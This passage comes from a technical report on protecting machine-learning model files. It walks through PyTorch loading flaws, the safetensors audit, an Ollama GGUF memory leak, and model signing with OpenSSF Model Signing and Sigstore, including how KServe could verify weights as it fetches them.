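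PyTorch's original change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, left the option off by default. PyTorch 2.6 turned it on by default in January 2025, after warnings that began with version 2.4. PyTorch described this as an important security improvement that would break compatibility with existing programs.

The restriction blocks checkpoints that store a whole model object rather than just its weights. The resulting error message lists two fixes, turning the restriction off or allowing the particular function the file needs, with a warning to use either only if the user trusts the source. Turning the restriction off is listed first and usually works, so a user in a hurry may well choose it.

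The new default does not affect programs that explicitly turn the restriction off, but an administrator can override them with an environment variable (a setting outside the program) that forces every call to `torch.load` into restricted mode.

### TorchScript files avoided the restriction

PyTorch's documentation described the restricted mode as safe, but a malicious file could still run code in every version up to 2.5.1, according to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025). Ji'an Zhou, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, found the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which OSV rates 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

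The restriction covered pickle files, but `torch.load` could also open TorchScript files, which store the code for a model's calculations along with its weights so the model can run without Python. `torch.load` passed these files to a separate reader that the restriction did not cover. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), summarizing a talk by Zhou and Li'shuo Song, reports that this reader offered more than 2,000 built-in operations.

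PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw by disabling the TorchScript reader in restricted mode. The mistake resembles vLLM's failures with `trust_remote_code`, where the developers enforced a rule on one code path and missed another.

Version 2.6 was also the first to use the restricted mode by default, so people who never changed the setting had not relied on the mode while it was faulty. The flaw mattered most to users of older versions who had turned the restriction on themselves and believed they could safely open untrusted files.

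vLLM's developers were among them. vLLM had been loading models without the restriction, which let a malicious model run code (CVE-2025-24357), so they turned `weights_only` on. Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, a security company's copy of a later advisory, explains that this did not solve the problem on older versions of PyTorch. vLLM's list of requirements specified PyTorch 2.5.1, so anyone who followed the official installation guide got a faulty version.

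A review of vLLM's code alone would probably not have found this mistake, because the developers had chosen the setting that PyTorch recommended. They had to update PyTorch. The PyTorch advisory came out in April 2025, almost three months after version 2.6, so people who had updated promptly were already safe. But Conference Intel reports that users remained exposed long after PyTorch released the fix because other projects required specific versions of PyTorch.

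### Allowed instructions could still corrupt memory

Zhou found another flaw in the restricted mode, CVE-2026-24747, which became public in January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates it 8.8 and describes two mistakes. The file reader let instructions meant for dictionaries act on other objects. It also failed to check that the number of values declared for a tensor matched the data in the file.

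A malicious file could use these mistakes to corrupt memory by making the program overwrite parts of its own memory that it should leave alone. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten may be able to run code. This attack did not need a forbidden function, so an allow list that limits what a file can request is not enough. The code that carries out the allowed requests must also be correct.

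An October 2025 revision of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* had warned of this possibility three months earlier. It says the restricted mode does not stop files that crash or overload a program, and that memory corruption "might still be possible". It adds that a file may load without trouble but create unexpected values that corrupt memory when other code later uses them.

NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* gives PyTorch 2.10.0 as the first fixed version. PyTorch had reached 2.15 by October 2026, so anyone who updates regularly should have the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the older PyTorch packages in its bookworm and trixie releases as vulnerable.

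Some automatic scanners may have missed the flaw. People install PyTorch as the package `torch`, but in February 2026 OSV listed the flaw under `pytorch`, with 0.1.2 and 1.0.2 as the only affected versions. A scanner that relied only on this entry would not have matched it to a normal installation.

### What safetensors removes

A safetensors file contains no instructions to run. Its header gives only the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, so the program reading it doesn't need to look up functions or build any objects other than tensors. But the format cannot store the other Python objects that a PyTorch checkpoint can hold, and PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* calls it the safest but most restricted option. In April 2026 Hugging Face said it was working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself could save models in this format.

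In March 2023 two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining the safetensors library. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity. The only finding about running code concerned a tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors, because the tool first has to open the unsafe PyTorch file. Hugging Face added a warning and asked users to confirm before going ahead.

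Most notably, the auditors found that the library did not check the tensors' positions against the file's total size, so a file with extra data added at the end would still load. They used this to make files that were valid both as safetensors and as another format, such as PDF, ZIP or the format used by Keras, another machine-learning library. Two programs could therefore load different models from the same file. Comparing hashes would not reveal the difference, because both programs would be hashing the same bytes.

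The library now rejects files with extra data at the end. Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. It left the other, about tensors that contain no numbers, unresolved because PyTorch produces such tensors and rejecting them would have broken existing models.

The auditors also worried about JSON, the text format of the header, because its rules don't specify how to handle some cases. If a header lists the same tensor twice, one reader may reject the file while another accepts it. The auditors recommended replacing JSON in the long term, but Hugging Face improved the documentation instead and still used JSON in 2026.

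### A GGUF file that leaked Ollama's memory

GGUF files also hold data rather than code, but until February 2026 a malformed one could make Ollama leak data from its memory. Dor Attias of the security company Cyera found this flaw, CVE-2026-7482, which has a severity score of 9.1.

Hartmann explains that a GGUF file lists each tensor's shape, and that Ollama used this shape to decide how many numbers to read when it converted a model to a different number format. Ollama did not check whether the file contained that many. If the listed shape required 1,000 numbers and the file held only ten, Ollama would read the ten and then continue into other data in its memory, which could include other users' conversations and the keys to online services. Ollama then included this data in the converted model.

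To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed to connect to an Ollama server, and internet scans had found about 300,000 that anyone could reach without a password. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, three weeks after Cyera reported it. Ollama did not mention security in the release notes, and the flaw did not get a catalogue number for another two months.

Neither a hash nor a signature would have stopped the attack by itself, because the attacker supplied the file and could have supplied both.

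The PyTorch, safetensors and Ollama readers all failed to check a file's description of its contents against the actual contents, but the consequences were very different.

| Reader | What it did not compare | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors library, 2023 | The tensors' positions and the total amount of data | Two programs load different models from one file |
| Ollama's GGUF reader, 2026 | A tensor's declared shape and its actual data | Private memory leaks |
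| PyTorch's restricted mode, 2026 | The declared number of values and the actual data | Memory corruption, which may let an attacker run code |

Part of the reason is probably that most of the safetensors library is written in Rust, which normally prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is meant to use. Dahlgren and colleagues rated the library's checks on incoming data as weak but its memory safety as strong, and expected bad files to cause crashes or unreliable behaviour.

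### LogoFAIL: a picture that broke signed firmware

PC firmware has had a similar problem with image files. Many PCs show the maker's logo as they start, so their firmware includes code to read them. In 2023 Binarly disclosed a group of flaws in this code, which it named LogoFAIL. The firmware was genuine and signed, but on many PCs the signature did not cover the logo. An attacker who could replace the logo could exploit a flaw in the image reader to run code before the operating system started.

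Either a signature on the logo or a correct image reader would have stopped this attack. A PC maker can reasonably sign every logo it installs, because it chooses them. Ollama's users choose models from many publishers, most of whom do not sign their files, so Ollama depends much more on a reader that safely handles malformed files.

### Why the check has to come before parsing

A loader has a misordered check if it parses a file, meaning it works out the file's structure and what its bytes represent, before checking the file's signature. If the file is an unrestricted pickle, any malicious instructions in it run before the check and could change the loader so that the check passes. A malformed data file can also exploit a flaw in the parser before the check begins.

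Hashing avoids this problem because it treats every file as a sequence of bytes. The same short, well-tested code works for pickle, safetensors and GGUF, without interpreting tensor shapes or calling functions named in the file.

A verifier still has to parse the manifest and the signature, which can go wrong. U-Boot's `hashed-strings` flaw, for example, could crash a device during verification. It is therefore safer to keep the manifest simple and to confirm that it is genuine before relying on anything in it.

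Checking first can also make safetensors less convenient. A program can read a few tensors from a safetensors file without loading the rest, but to verify a single hash covering the whole file, it must read all of it. A hash tree, like the one Android uses for large partitions, would let the program verify only the parts it needs.

### Modelstamp

Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, describes a Python library that checks saved models before loading them. When a user saves a model, Modelstamp writes a manifest beside it with the file's SHA-256 hash, its size, and the versions of Python and related software on the computer. When someone loads the model, Modelstamp goes through these steps:

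1. It reads the manifest and checks that its format is valid.
2. If the user has supplied a secret key, it uses the key to confirm that the manifest is genuine.
3. It compares the model file's size and hash with the manifest.
4. It compares the software on the computer with the versions in the manifest.
5. It loads the model.

A failure in any of the first three steps stops the process. Modelstamp checks the size first because that is quick, but it still checks the hash when the size matches. One user reported that Ollama had accepted a matching size in place of the hash. A difference in software produces only a warning unless the user chooses a stricter setting.

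Modelstamp's software comparison is useful because an unchanged file can behave differently with a different reader. But it cannot distinguish improvements from other changes. A security update to a library triggers the same warning as a return to a faulty version, and under the strict setting the update would stop the model from loading.

Dhekne measured how long the check takes, without the time needed to load the model:

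| File size | Typical time to verify |
|---|---|
| 10 MiB | 0.032 seconds |
| 100 MiB | 0.326 seconds |
| 1 GiB | 3.334 seconds |

The time grows in proportion to the file's size, so at the same speed a 100 GB model would take a little over five minutes, consistent with Spoczynski and Melara's estimate of several minutes. These figures come from one computer that had recently read the files, so a first read from slow storage could take longer.

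Dhekne also tried eight kinds of tampering. Modelstamp rejected four and accepted four, as the design predicted. It accepted:

- a replacement model with a matching manifest, when neither had a secret key to protect it;
- changes to the description of the model in an unprotected manifest;
- a replacement made by someone who had the secret key;
- an older model with its original, valid manifest.

The secret key is poorly suited to public models because, unlike a public key, it lets anyone who can check a manifest also forge one.

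Modelstamp may also have a gap between check and use, because it reads the file once to compute the hash and Python then reads it again to load the model. Someone who changed the file between the two reads might get past the check, as with Intel Boot Guard. Dhekne excludes attackers who can interfere with Modelstamp itself, but an attacker may be able to change a file on shared storage without that ability.

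Modelstamp does not make pickle safe. If a model was malicious when its user first saved it, Modelstamp will confirm that it is unchanged and then load it. Dhekne did not test the library with PyTorch or safetensors files, so the test results do not show how well it would work for most large language models.

### When weights are only data

Whether weights are "only data" depends on the loader as well as the file. By default, PyTorch 2.5 runs a pickle checkpoint as a program and calls any function the file names, while PyTorch 2.10 treats the same checkpoint as a limited set of instructions for rebuilding tensors.

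| What happens when the file loads | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The file runs as a program | A malicious pickle file in an unrestricted loader | A loader that refuses to run code, or a check for a trusted signature before loading |
| The data exploits a flaw in the reader | A malformed GGUF file in an old version of Ollama | A corrected reader, or a check for a trusted signature before parsing |
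| The reader handles the data correctly | A valid safetensors file | A signature can confirm who published the weights, but not that the model behaves well |

A device has to run firmware as a program, so it needs some way to decide whose firmware to accept. A loader can read a weights file without running any code from it, so it can prevent the first kind of attack even when nobody has signed the model. A boot ROM cannot do this for firmware.

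## The OpenSSF standard for signing models

A good loader can read a safetensors file without running any code from it, but the weights in the file may not be the ones the publisher released. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format that lets users check whether the weights are the publisher's. OpenSSF announced it as a standard in June 2025, two months after the first stable version of its software library.

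### How OMS signs and verifies a model

OMS treats a model as a folder of files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that works with files of any type and size, including weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The publisher's software signs them in four steps:

1. It computes a hash of each file, normally with SHA-256.
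2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file, often named `model.sig`.

The user's software then does the following:

1. It checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that it belongs to the signer the user expects.
2. It hashes the files on the user's disk.
3. It compares the new hashes with the signed ones.

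The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends OMS and explains the reasons for its design in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). If publishers signed each file separately, users would have to fetch and check many signatures, and the files could get out of sync. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) adds that people could combine signed files that the publisher never meant to be used together. U-Boot's developers introduced signed configurations to prevent the same kind of mixing.

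OMS also avoids one of U-Boot's mistakes. Its manifest lists each file by its full path within the folder, so two files with the same name in different subfolders have separate entries.

OMS keeps the signature in its own file, so it can work with safetensors, GGUF and any future format without changing them. The drawback is that someone can copy a model without copying its signature.

The software can save time by dividing large files into 1 GB pieces and hashing several pieces at once, according to *model_signing.hashing* in Sigstore's library documentation. This makes the manifest longer. The developers may later add hashes for individual tensors.

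### An example with three files

Suppose a toy model has three files, each containing a single word. After the publisher signs it, someone changes the configuration file and adds a notes file.

| File | Signed contents | Signed hash begins | Contents now | New hash begins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | hello | 2cf24dba | Hello | 185f8db3 | Changed |
| `tokenizer.json` | abc | ba7816bf | abc | ba7816bf | Matches |
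| `model.safetensors` | test | 9f86d081 | test | 9f86d081 | Matches |
| `notes.txt` | (no file) | (none) | world | 486ea462 | Not in the manifest |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because nobody has changed the manifest. Verification fails when the software compares the hashes. Even if the user restored the original `config.json`, the model would still fail verification because of `notes.txt`.

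Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models, deleted its configuration file, and got the error "Signature mismatch". Later versions of the library give more detail about the cause, which helps users tell a stray notes file from altered weights.

Hubs often offer the same model in several formats, and someone who downloads only the safetensors version may see verification fail even though nobody has tampered with it. CoSAI says that a signature is valid only if every component matches, and IBM tells Granite users to make sure that no files are missing before they verify. However, CoSAI also points out that separate hashes make it possible to verify only the files a user needs.

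### Ordinary keys and Sigstore

A publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, stored in a file or on a security device, and give users the public key or a certificate. Most companies are familiar with this method, but to avoid a leak like AMI's, they have to protect the key for as long as anyone trusts it.

Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, replaces the long-lived key with an online account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the process:

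1. The publisher logs in to an account with a company such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. The publisher's computer makes a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account.
3. The computer signs with the new private key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log. Anyone can read the log, and its design lets outsiders detect any change to past entries.
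5. The user's software checks the certificate, the account name, the signature and the log entry.

The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. It will have expired by the time most people download the model, but the log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. PC firmware has no such record for old bootloaders and ignores the expiry date.

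Sigstore reduces the risk of a leaked key but makes the security of the publisher's account more important. Someone who takes over the account can get a genuine certificate and sign in the publisher's name. The log would record this, but the publisher would have to check the log to notice. Sigstore therefore recommends that publishers monitor the log regularly and use two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

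Sigstore offers a monitoring tool, but *Threat Model* says the tool can search for identities in only one type of log entry. The OMS library appears to use a different type, so publishers should confirm that the tool can find their model signatures before relying on it.

Users also have to trust Sigstore, because an attacker who controlled its certificate service could issue certificates in anyone's name. To help it recover from such an attack, Sigstore keeps its most important keys offline and divides them among people in different places and organisations.

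Whichever method the publisher chooses, the user must decide whose signature to accept. The main page of Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation explains that verification has no default settings because there are no sensible ones. An iPhone comes with Apple's public key built in, so its owner doesn't have to make this decision. A person who downloads a Granite model has to find the email address that IBM uses for signing and give it to the software. If they enter the wrong person's address, the software will accept a valid signature from that person.

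### Which files the signature covers

By default, the library ignores the folders `.git/` and `.github/` and the files `.gitattributes` and `.gitignore`. They belong to Git, a system for tracking changes to files, and normally don't affect how a model runs. The publisher can also exclude other files, such as a README, or entire folders.

| File in the model's folder | What the library does by default |
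|---|---|
| In the manifest and unchanged | Accepts it |
| In the manifest but changed or missing | Fails |
| On the ignore list | Skips it |
| On neither list | Fails |
| A symbolic link, which points to another file or folder | Stops with an error |

Until version 1.1.0, released in autumn 2025, users had to repeat the publisher's choices about which files to ignore. Sigstore's *Releases*, the library's release notes, report that the signature file now records the ignored files and the library skips them during verification.

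This list is safe only if the signature covers it. A signature file contains both signed information and unsigned supporting material, and the release notes do not specify which part contains the list. It is probably in the signed part, where the format puts its description of the model. If so, nobody can add to the list without invalidating the signature.

U-Boot's `hashed-nodes` list had no such protection. OMS also handles omissions more safely than U-Boot's old code did, because the OMS library starts with every file in the folder and rejects any it can't account for. If a publisher forgets to sign a file, users get an error instead of an unchecked file.

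Version 1.1.0 also added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that accepts extra files, which helps people who keep their own notes beside a model. But it brings back some of the risk in U-Boot's approach, because the loader might read a file that nobody has signed. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to using OMS for folders of instructions and scripts that AI agents follow, recommends the stricter default for production use unless there is a documented reason to allow additions.

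Even the strict check can miss a file that the loader opens, because OMS does not check whether the publisher's ignore list includes such files. The library also checks only the model's folder, so it misses any code that the loader fetches from another repository.

### Version 2 and the missing line

A publisher or user may want to sign other statements about a model, called attestations, such as a test score or a record that the model is a quantised copy of another. In July 2026 Mihai Maruseac, who leads the project, said on an OpenSSF podcast that the present format allows only one statement per signature file. A model with a long history could end up with a few weight files and dozens of signature files.

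The developers want version 2 to put all the statements in a single file. They first considered a text file with one signed statement on each line, but Maruseac said "somebody could just delete a line". Each remaining line would still have a valid signature, so nothing would show that the file was incomplete. Some tools might also be unable to interpret some lines.

Ralph Bean, a developer at Red Hat, favours the single file and proposed it in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, Bean argues that the model's own signature should not cover the other statements. People will keep adding statements, such as the results of new security scans, after a model's release, and each addition would invalidate a signature that covered them. A company that removed one old statement would also have to discard the publisher's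 signature.

Bean's answer to deletion is for users to set their own rules. For example, a company could refuse any model without a security scan signed by a particular team. This should work well for statements the company knows to expect, but a rule can't require a statement that nobody in the company has heard of. A signed list of all statements would reveal a deletion, but someone would have to sign a new list after every addition. When Maruseac spoke in July, the developers had not agreed on a format.

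They also have to decide how the library should treat these extra files. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed ignoring them by default, including any file whose name ends in `.sig` or `.sigstore.json`. This would be convenient but looser than the current list, because it would exclude any number of files by name alone. In April 2026 the developers put the change on hold until Maruseac could propose a general policy on exclusions.

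### Mistakes in the checking software

The first stable version of the OMS command-line tool had a serious bug. When verification failed, the tool could also print that it had passed and return a success code to other programs. A person might have noticed the contradictory messages, but an automated system that relied on the success code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

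This was a skipped check, like the one in Ollama's Windows updater. The OMS tool compared the hashes, but a mismatch didn't change the result it returned. Version 0.3.0 had already included a fix to make the tool stop when a model failed verification. A test that runs the whole tool on an altered model and checks the final success code should catch this kind of mistake.

Version 1.0.1 also restored support for signatures from an experimental version that some organisations had already deployed. The release notes describe the old behaviour as copied "bug for bug". This kept existing signatures working, but it also lets a new version of the library apply old rules.

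A more complicated flaw, CVE-2026-22703, affected Cosign, a separate Sigstore tool for signing container images (packages that hold a program and what it needs to run). GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) explains that Cosign should check that a log entry is genuine and that it refers to the file, signature and key being verified. In some configurations Cosign skipped the second check, so it could accept a genuine log entry about something unrelated.

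To exploit the flaw, an attacker still needed the victim's signing key or account. The attacker could then sign a file and supply an unrelated log entry, so the victim would not find the signing event when checking the log for misuse.

GitLab rates the severity at 5.5 out of 10, which seems reasonable given what the attacker must already have. The flaw affected the default settings of Cosign version 2 but not version 3, and version 2.6.2 fixed it. Cosign's developers had fixed the same problem before but reintroduced it while reorganising their code. This time they added a test to keep it from recurring.

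The OMS library was probably not affected. GitLab's entry names only Cosign, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists Sigstore's Python library, but not Cosign, among the software that the OMS library needs. *Fuzz introspector* (2025), an automatically generated map of the OMS code, shows it calling a function in that Python library that validates the contents of a log entry. This is good evidence that OMS uses different code from Cosign's for the check, though it does not prove that the code is free of mistakes. Models signed with ordinary keys do not depend on the log.

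### When to sign and what to record

CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as they create it. If they wait until publication, someone inside the company could alter the model first, and the publisher would sign the altered version. CoSAI also suggests signing again at publication.

CoSAI recommends that users verify a model after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. They should first decide whether to trust the signer, then check the files. They can also add their own rules, such as a ban on pickle files.

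CoSAI describes three levels of maturity:

| Level | What the signatures record | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | Who signed the model and what its files contained | A user detects altered weights |
| 2. Chaining and lineage | Which other models or data it came from | A company traces a quantised model to the original |
| 3. Structured attestations and policy | How the publisher made and tested it | A company automatically blocks models without an approved test |

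Ordinary OMS signatures provide the first level. The second would help with quantised models, because their files no longer match the original publisher's signature. Whoever quantised the model can sign the new files and add a statement about where they came from, but the user then has to trust that person or company as well.

CoSAI exaggerates when it claims that signing "completely eliminates" the risk of a hub altering a model. Signing protects only users who verify the signature and know who should have signed. A hub could still give those users an older model with a valid signature.

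### Who signs their models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs just before publication, which is later than CoSAI's ideal. The catalogue marks signed models with a badge, and users can download NVIDIA's certificate and check the signature. NVIDIA also signs its copies of other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. That signature identifies the copy as NVIDIA's but does not prove that the copy matches the original.

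OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has also adopted OMS. Maruseac said that Kaggle's software signs a model when someone uploads it and that Kaggle's servers then verify the signature. Publishers therefore don't need to learn a new tool. Users can rely on Kaggle's check or verify the model themselves.

IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that future changes may break existing uses. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list signing and verifying AI models as a "Technology Preview". securesign's *Model Transparency*, a modified version of the OMS library, adds support for models stored as container images.

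Hugging Face is the most important hub because it has far more models than the others. Bean noted in the proposal for the single file that Hugging Face did not yet have a feature for signing the models it receives, although the OMS developers hoped to work with it on one. Publishers can still upload their own OMS signatures as ordinary files, as IBM does.

Hugging Face has long let people sign commits, the individual changes to a repository, but few did. In 2023, signatures appeared in only 132 (about 0.2%) of the 63,182 repositories in the dataset from *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023). Signed commits also give weaker protection than OMS, because a repository can mix signed and unsigned changes.

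In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found that only 20.2% of signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 68.5% on Maven, a collection of Java software, and all of those on Docker Hub, which hosts container images. Both studies predate OMS, so their figures do not show how many publishers use it now.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied what leads people to sign. Almost everyone signed on Maven, which required it, and Docker Hub's dedicated tools helped people sign correctly. News of major attacks had no noticeable effect on signing. Kaggle's automatic signing will therefore probably achieve more than publishing a standard alone. A similar feature on Hugging Face would probably make the biggest difference.

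### Who checks the signatures

Signing has spread faster than automatic verification. In October 2023 Google was working to have AI frameworks sign models when saving them and verify them when loading them. In July 2026 Maruseac still described this as a future possibility, giving PyTorch and JAX, Google's framework, as examples. Maruseac also suggested adding OMS to tools such as Ollama, which download models for the user.

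Some organisations can add a check to their own servers, but most people have to run the OMS tool themselves. Even NVIDIA's NIM software for running models automatically verifies only checksums, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives separate instructions for checking the signature.

A manual check right after download also leaves a check-to-use gap. Maruseac proposes moving the verified model to storage where nobody can change it. This closes the gap as long as the loader reads the model from there.

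## Checking weights on their way into a server

When a company serves a model to many users, its servers start and stop copies of the model automatically as demand changes, and each new copy may have to fetch the weights again. The company cannot rely on someone running the OMS tool by hand, so the software that fetches the weights would have to check them every time.

In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) looked for the right place to put this check in KServe, an open-source system for running models on clusters (groups of computers that share work). KServe relies on Kubernetes, which manages the programs on a cluster and can already refuse a program that lacks a trusted signature. But in July 2026 KServe had no such check for weights it downloads from ordinary online storage.

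### Approval comes before the download

Programs on Kubernetes come as container images. When someone asks to run one, a component called an admission controller can check the image's signature and refuse the request if the check fails. If the request identifies the image by its digest, the cluster will download exactly the image the controller approved.

A model usually reaches KServe in a different way:

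1. An operator writes a request that gives the model's location, such as a folder in online storage or a Hugging Face repository.
2. The admission controller approves the request.
3. KServe's downloader, known as the storage initializer, fetches the files from that location.
4. The downloader saves them to a volume, a storage area that it shares with the model server, and exits.
5. The model server loads the weights and starts answering users.

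The controller decides whether to approve a location in step 2, before the weights arrive in step 3, so it cannot check the files themselves. If an attacker has taken over the storage, KServe will serve whatever the downloader receives.

A controller could look up the model's digest or signature online before approving the request. Kliukovkin points out that the files could still change between the lookup and the download. Something therefore has to check the bytes as they arrive.

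Another solution is to put the weights in a container image, so the usual image checks apply. This works only if Kubernetes itself fetches the image.

| How the model reaches the server | What fetches it | Can the controller tie its approval to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|
| Files in online storage or on a hub | KServe's downloader | No |
| An image that KServe unpacks (under review in July 2026) | KServe's downloader | No |
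| An image that runs beside the model server | Kubernetes | Yes, if the request gives a digest |
| An image attached as read-only storage | Kubernetes | Yes, if the request gives a digest |

KServe has adopted Kliukovkin's code for attaching an image as storage. Operators still have to set up image verification, because the common tools for it need custom settings to find images attached this way.

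More operators may adopt images for speed than for security. In Kliukovkin's tests, a computer that already had a 140 GB image started another copy of the model in 11.7 seconds, compared with about 41 minutes to download the files again. The first start took about twice as long as an ordinary download, because the computer had to write the image to disk and then unpack it. Someone also has to package the model as an image, and most operators still use ordinary files.

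### A fixed digest or a trusted signature

For ordinary files, Kliukovkin proposes adding two checks to KServe's downloader. Operators could use either or both.

With digest pinning, the operator puts the expected digest in the request, and the downloader rejects a model that does not match. A model normally has several files, so this digest covers a manifest of their hashes. Pinning protects against corrupted files, compromised storage and a location that now points to a different version. The operator has to get the digest from a source the attacker does not control.

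With signature verification, the downloader checks the model's OMS signature and confirms that it belongs to a signer the operator has chosen. The operator can then accept a new version without looking up its digest. But a signature check alone accepts anything that signer has ever signed, including old versions, so an attacker can supply an old version in place of the current one. This is called a replay, or rollback, attack.

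Suppose a publisher signs version 1 of a model, finds a serious fault in it, and releases version 2. An operator who wants version 2 could set up the downloader in three ways:

| What the downloader receives | Check the digest of version 2 | Check the publisher's signature | Check the signature, model name and version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2, unchanged | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Version 2 with altered weights | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
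| Version 1 with its original signature | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Another model from the same publisher | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| A false model signed with the publisher's stolen key | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts if the name and version match |

Kliukovkin therefore proposes checking the signed model name as well as the signer, and also the version if the publisher recorded one. Without a signed version, the downloader cannot use this check to tell version 1 from version 2.

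Pinning is the strictest option, but it keeps the operator on version 2 even if the publisher later withdraws that version. It works poorly for an operator who wants to follow the latest revision of a Hugging Face repository, because every update changes the digest and stops the model from starting.

Kliukovkin leaves open how KServe should ensure that a signed model is recent enough. KServe could record the newest version it has accepted, as Android phones do. This would be harder for models, because a publisher may maintain several versions at once, and a quantised copy is neither newer nor older than the original in any useful sense.

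### What happens when a check fails

The proposal has two modes. In "enforce" mode, the model does not start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking software. The mode has to be this strict because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The same attacker could stop the model from starting, but Kliukovkin accepts that risk to avoid serving false weights.

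In "warn" mode, KServe reports the problem but starts the model anyway. This gives an operator time to find unsigned models before enforcing the rule, but it offers no protection. Only someone with authority over the whole cluster could change a team's mode, so that the team couldn't weaken its own checks by accident.

KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026), published that April, listed many new features, but none checked a model's digest or signature. The same release did use hashes to pin the outside tools in KServe's automated build process to exact versions, to guard against tampering.

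Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an early test version of a separate program that some clusters can already use to verify OMS signatures. The program adds a verification step before the model server starts, and the server doesn't start if the check fails. But it checks only models that are already on a volume, and the cluster skips the check if the operator hasn't added a particular label to the request.

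General security advice may not prompt operators to add a check when weights load. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for protecting weights during deployment, including encryption, limited access and storage on secure servers. These mainly address theft, and none includes verifying a signature or digest when a model loads.

### How much time hashing adds

Kliukovkin compared hashing a model while it downloads with hashing it afterwards. These are the typical times in seconds:

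| Method | 14 GB model | 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 | 2,220.4 |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 | 2,219.8 |
| Download, then hash | 203.6 | 3,406.8 |

Hashing the weights during the download changed the total time by less than 0.1%, too little to distinguish from normal variation. Hashing them in a separate pass added 7% for the smaller model and 53%, or almost 20 minutes, for the larger one.

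The difference comes mostly from the disk. The test computer had 32 GB of memory, so it could keep the 14 GB model there and hash it at roughly 1 GB per second. It had to read the 140 GB model back from a disk that could supply at most 125 MiB per second.

A computer with a faster disk would need less time. For example, at about 310 MiB per second, close to the speed Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, hashing 140 GB would take about seven minutes:

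- 140 GB is about 133,500 MiB.
- 133,500 ÷ 310 is about 431 seconds, or 7.2 minutes.

The 140 GB model arrived at an average of 63 MB per second, far more slowly than the processor could hash it, so hashing during the download added almost no time. In a data centre with much faster storage, weights could arrive faster than one processor core can hash them. Several cores would then have to share the work, as the OMS library allows, or the check would slow the download.

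The tests ran on one rented computer, which also hosted the storage service, and used mostly random data in place of real weights. Random data is reasonable for measuring hashing because the time depends on the number of bytes, not their values. Kliukovkin did not measure the time needed to verify the signature itself. That time does not grow with the size of the model, but checking a Sigstore signature may involve contacting an online service.

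### Sentry: hashing on the GPU

Hashing weights during the download does not catch later changes. To catch those, a loader would have to check the weights every time it uses them, so hashing speed matters more. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a fairly small language model of about 8.6 GB, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Some servers also send weights straight from storage to the GPU, so the CPU cannot hash them on the way.

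Sentry is a software library that hashes the weights on the GPU. An ordinary SHA-256 calculation works through a file in order, because each step needs the result of the previous one. A GPU is fast because it can do thousands of calculations at once, so Sentry uses a hash tree, as Android does for large partitions. Sentry hashes many blocks of 8,192 bytes at the same time, combines the results into a single hash, and compares this with the one the publisher signed.

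PyTorch scatters a model's layers around GPU memory, which makes them harder to hash together. Gan and Ghodsi tried copying all the layers into one continuous area, but this doubled the memory needed. Hashing the layers in place took only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL and was usually the fastest method. Sentry can also produce a separate hash for each layer, which is slower but lets a developer confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

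When Sentry hashed the layers in place, it was 11 to 269 times as fast as the main processor. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a newer hash method. With SHA-256, the gain for that model was smaller, up to about 52 times on the best GPU, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. The comparison favours the GPU because the main processor hashed the data in sequence instead of sharing the work among its cores.

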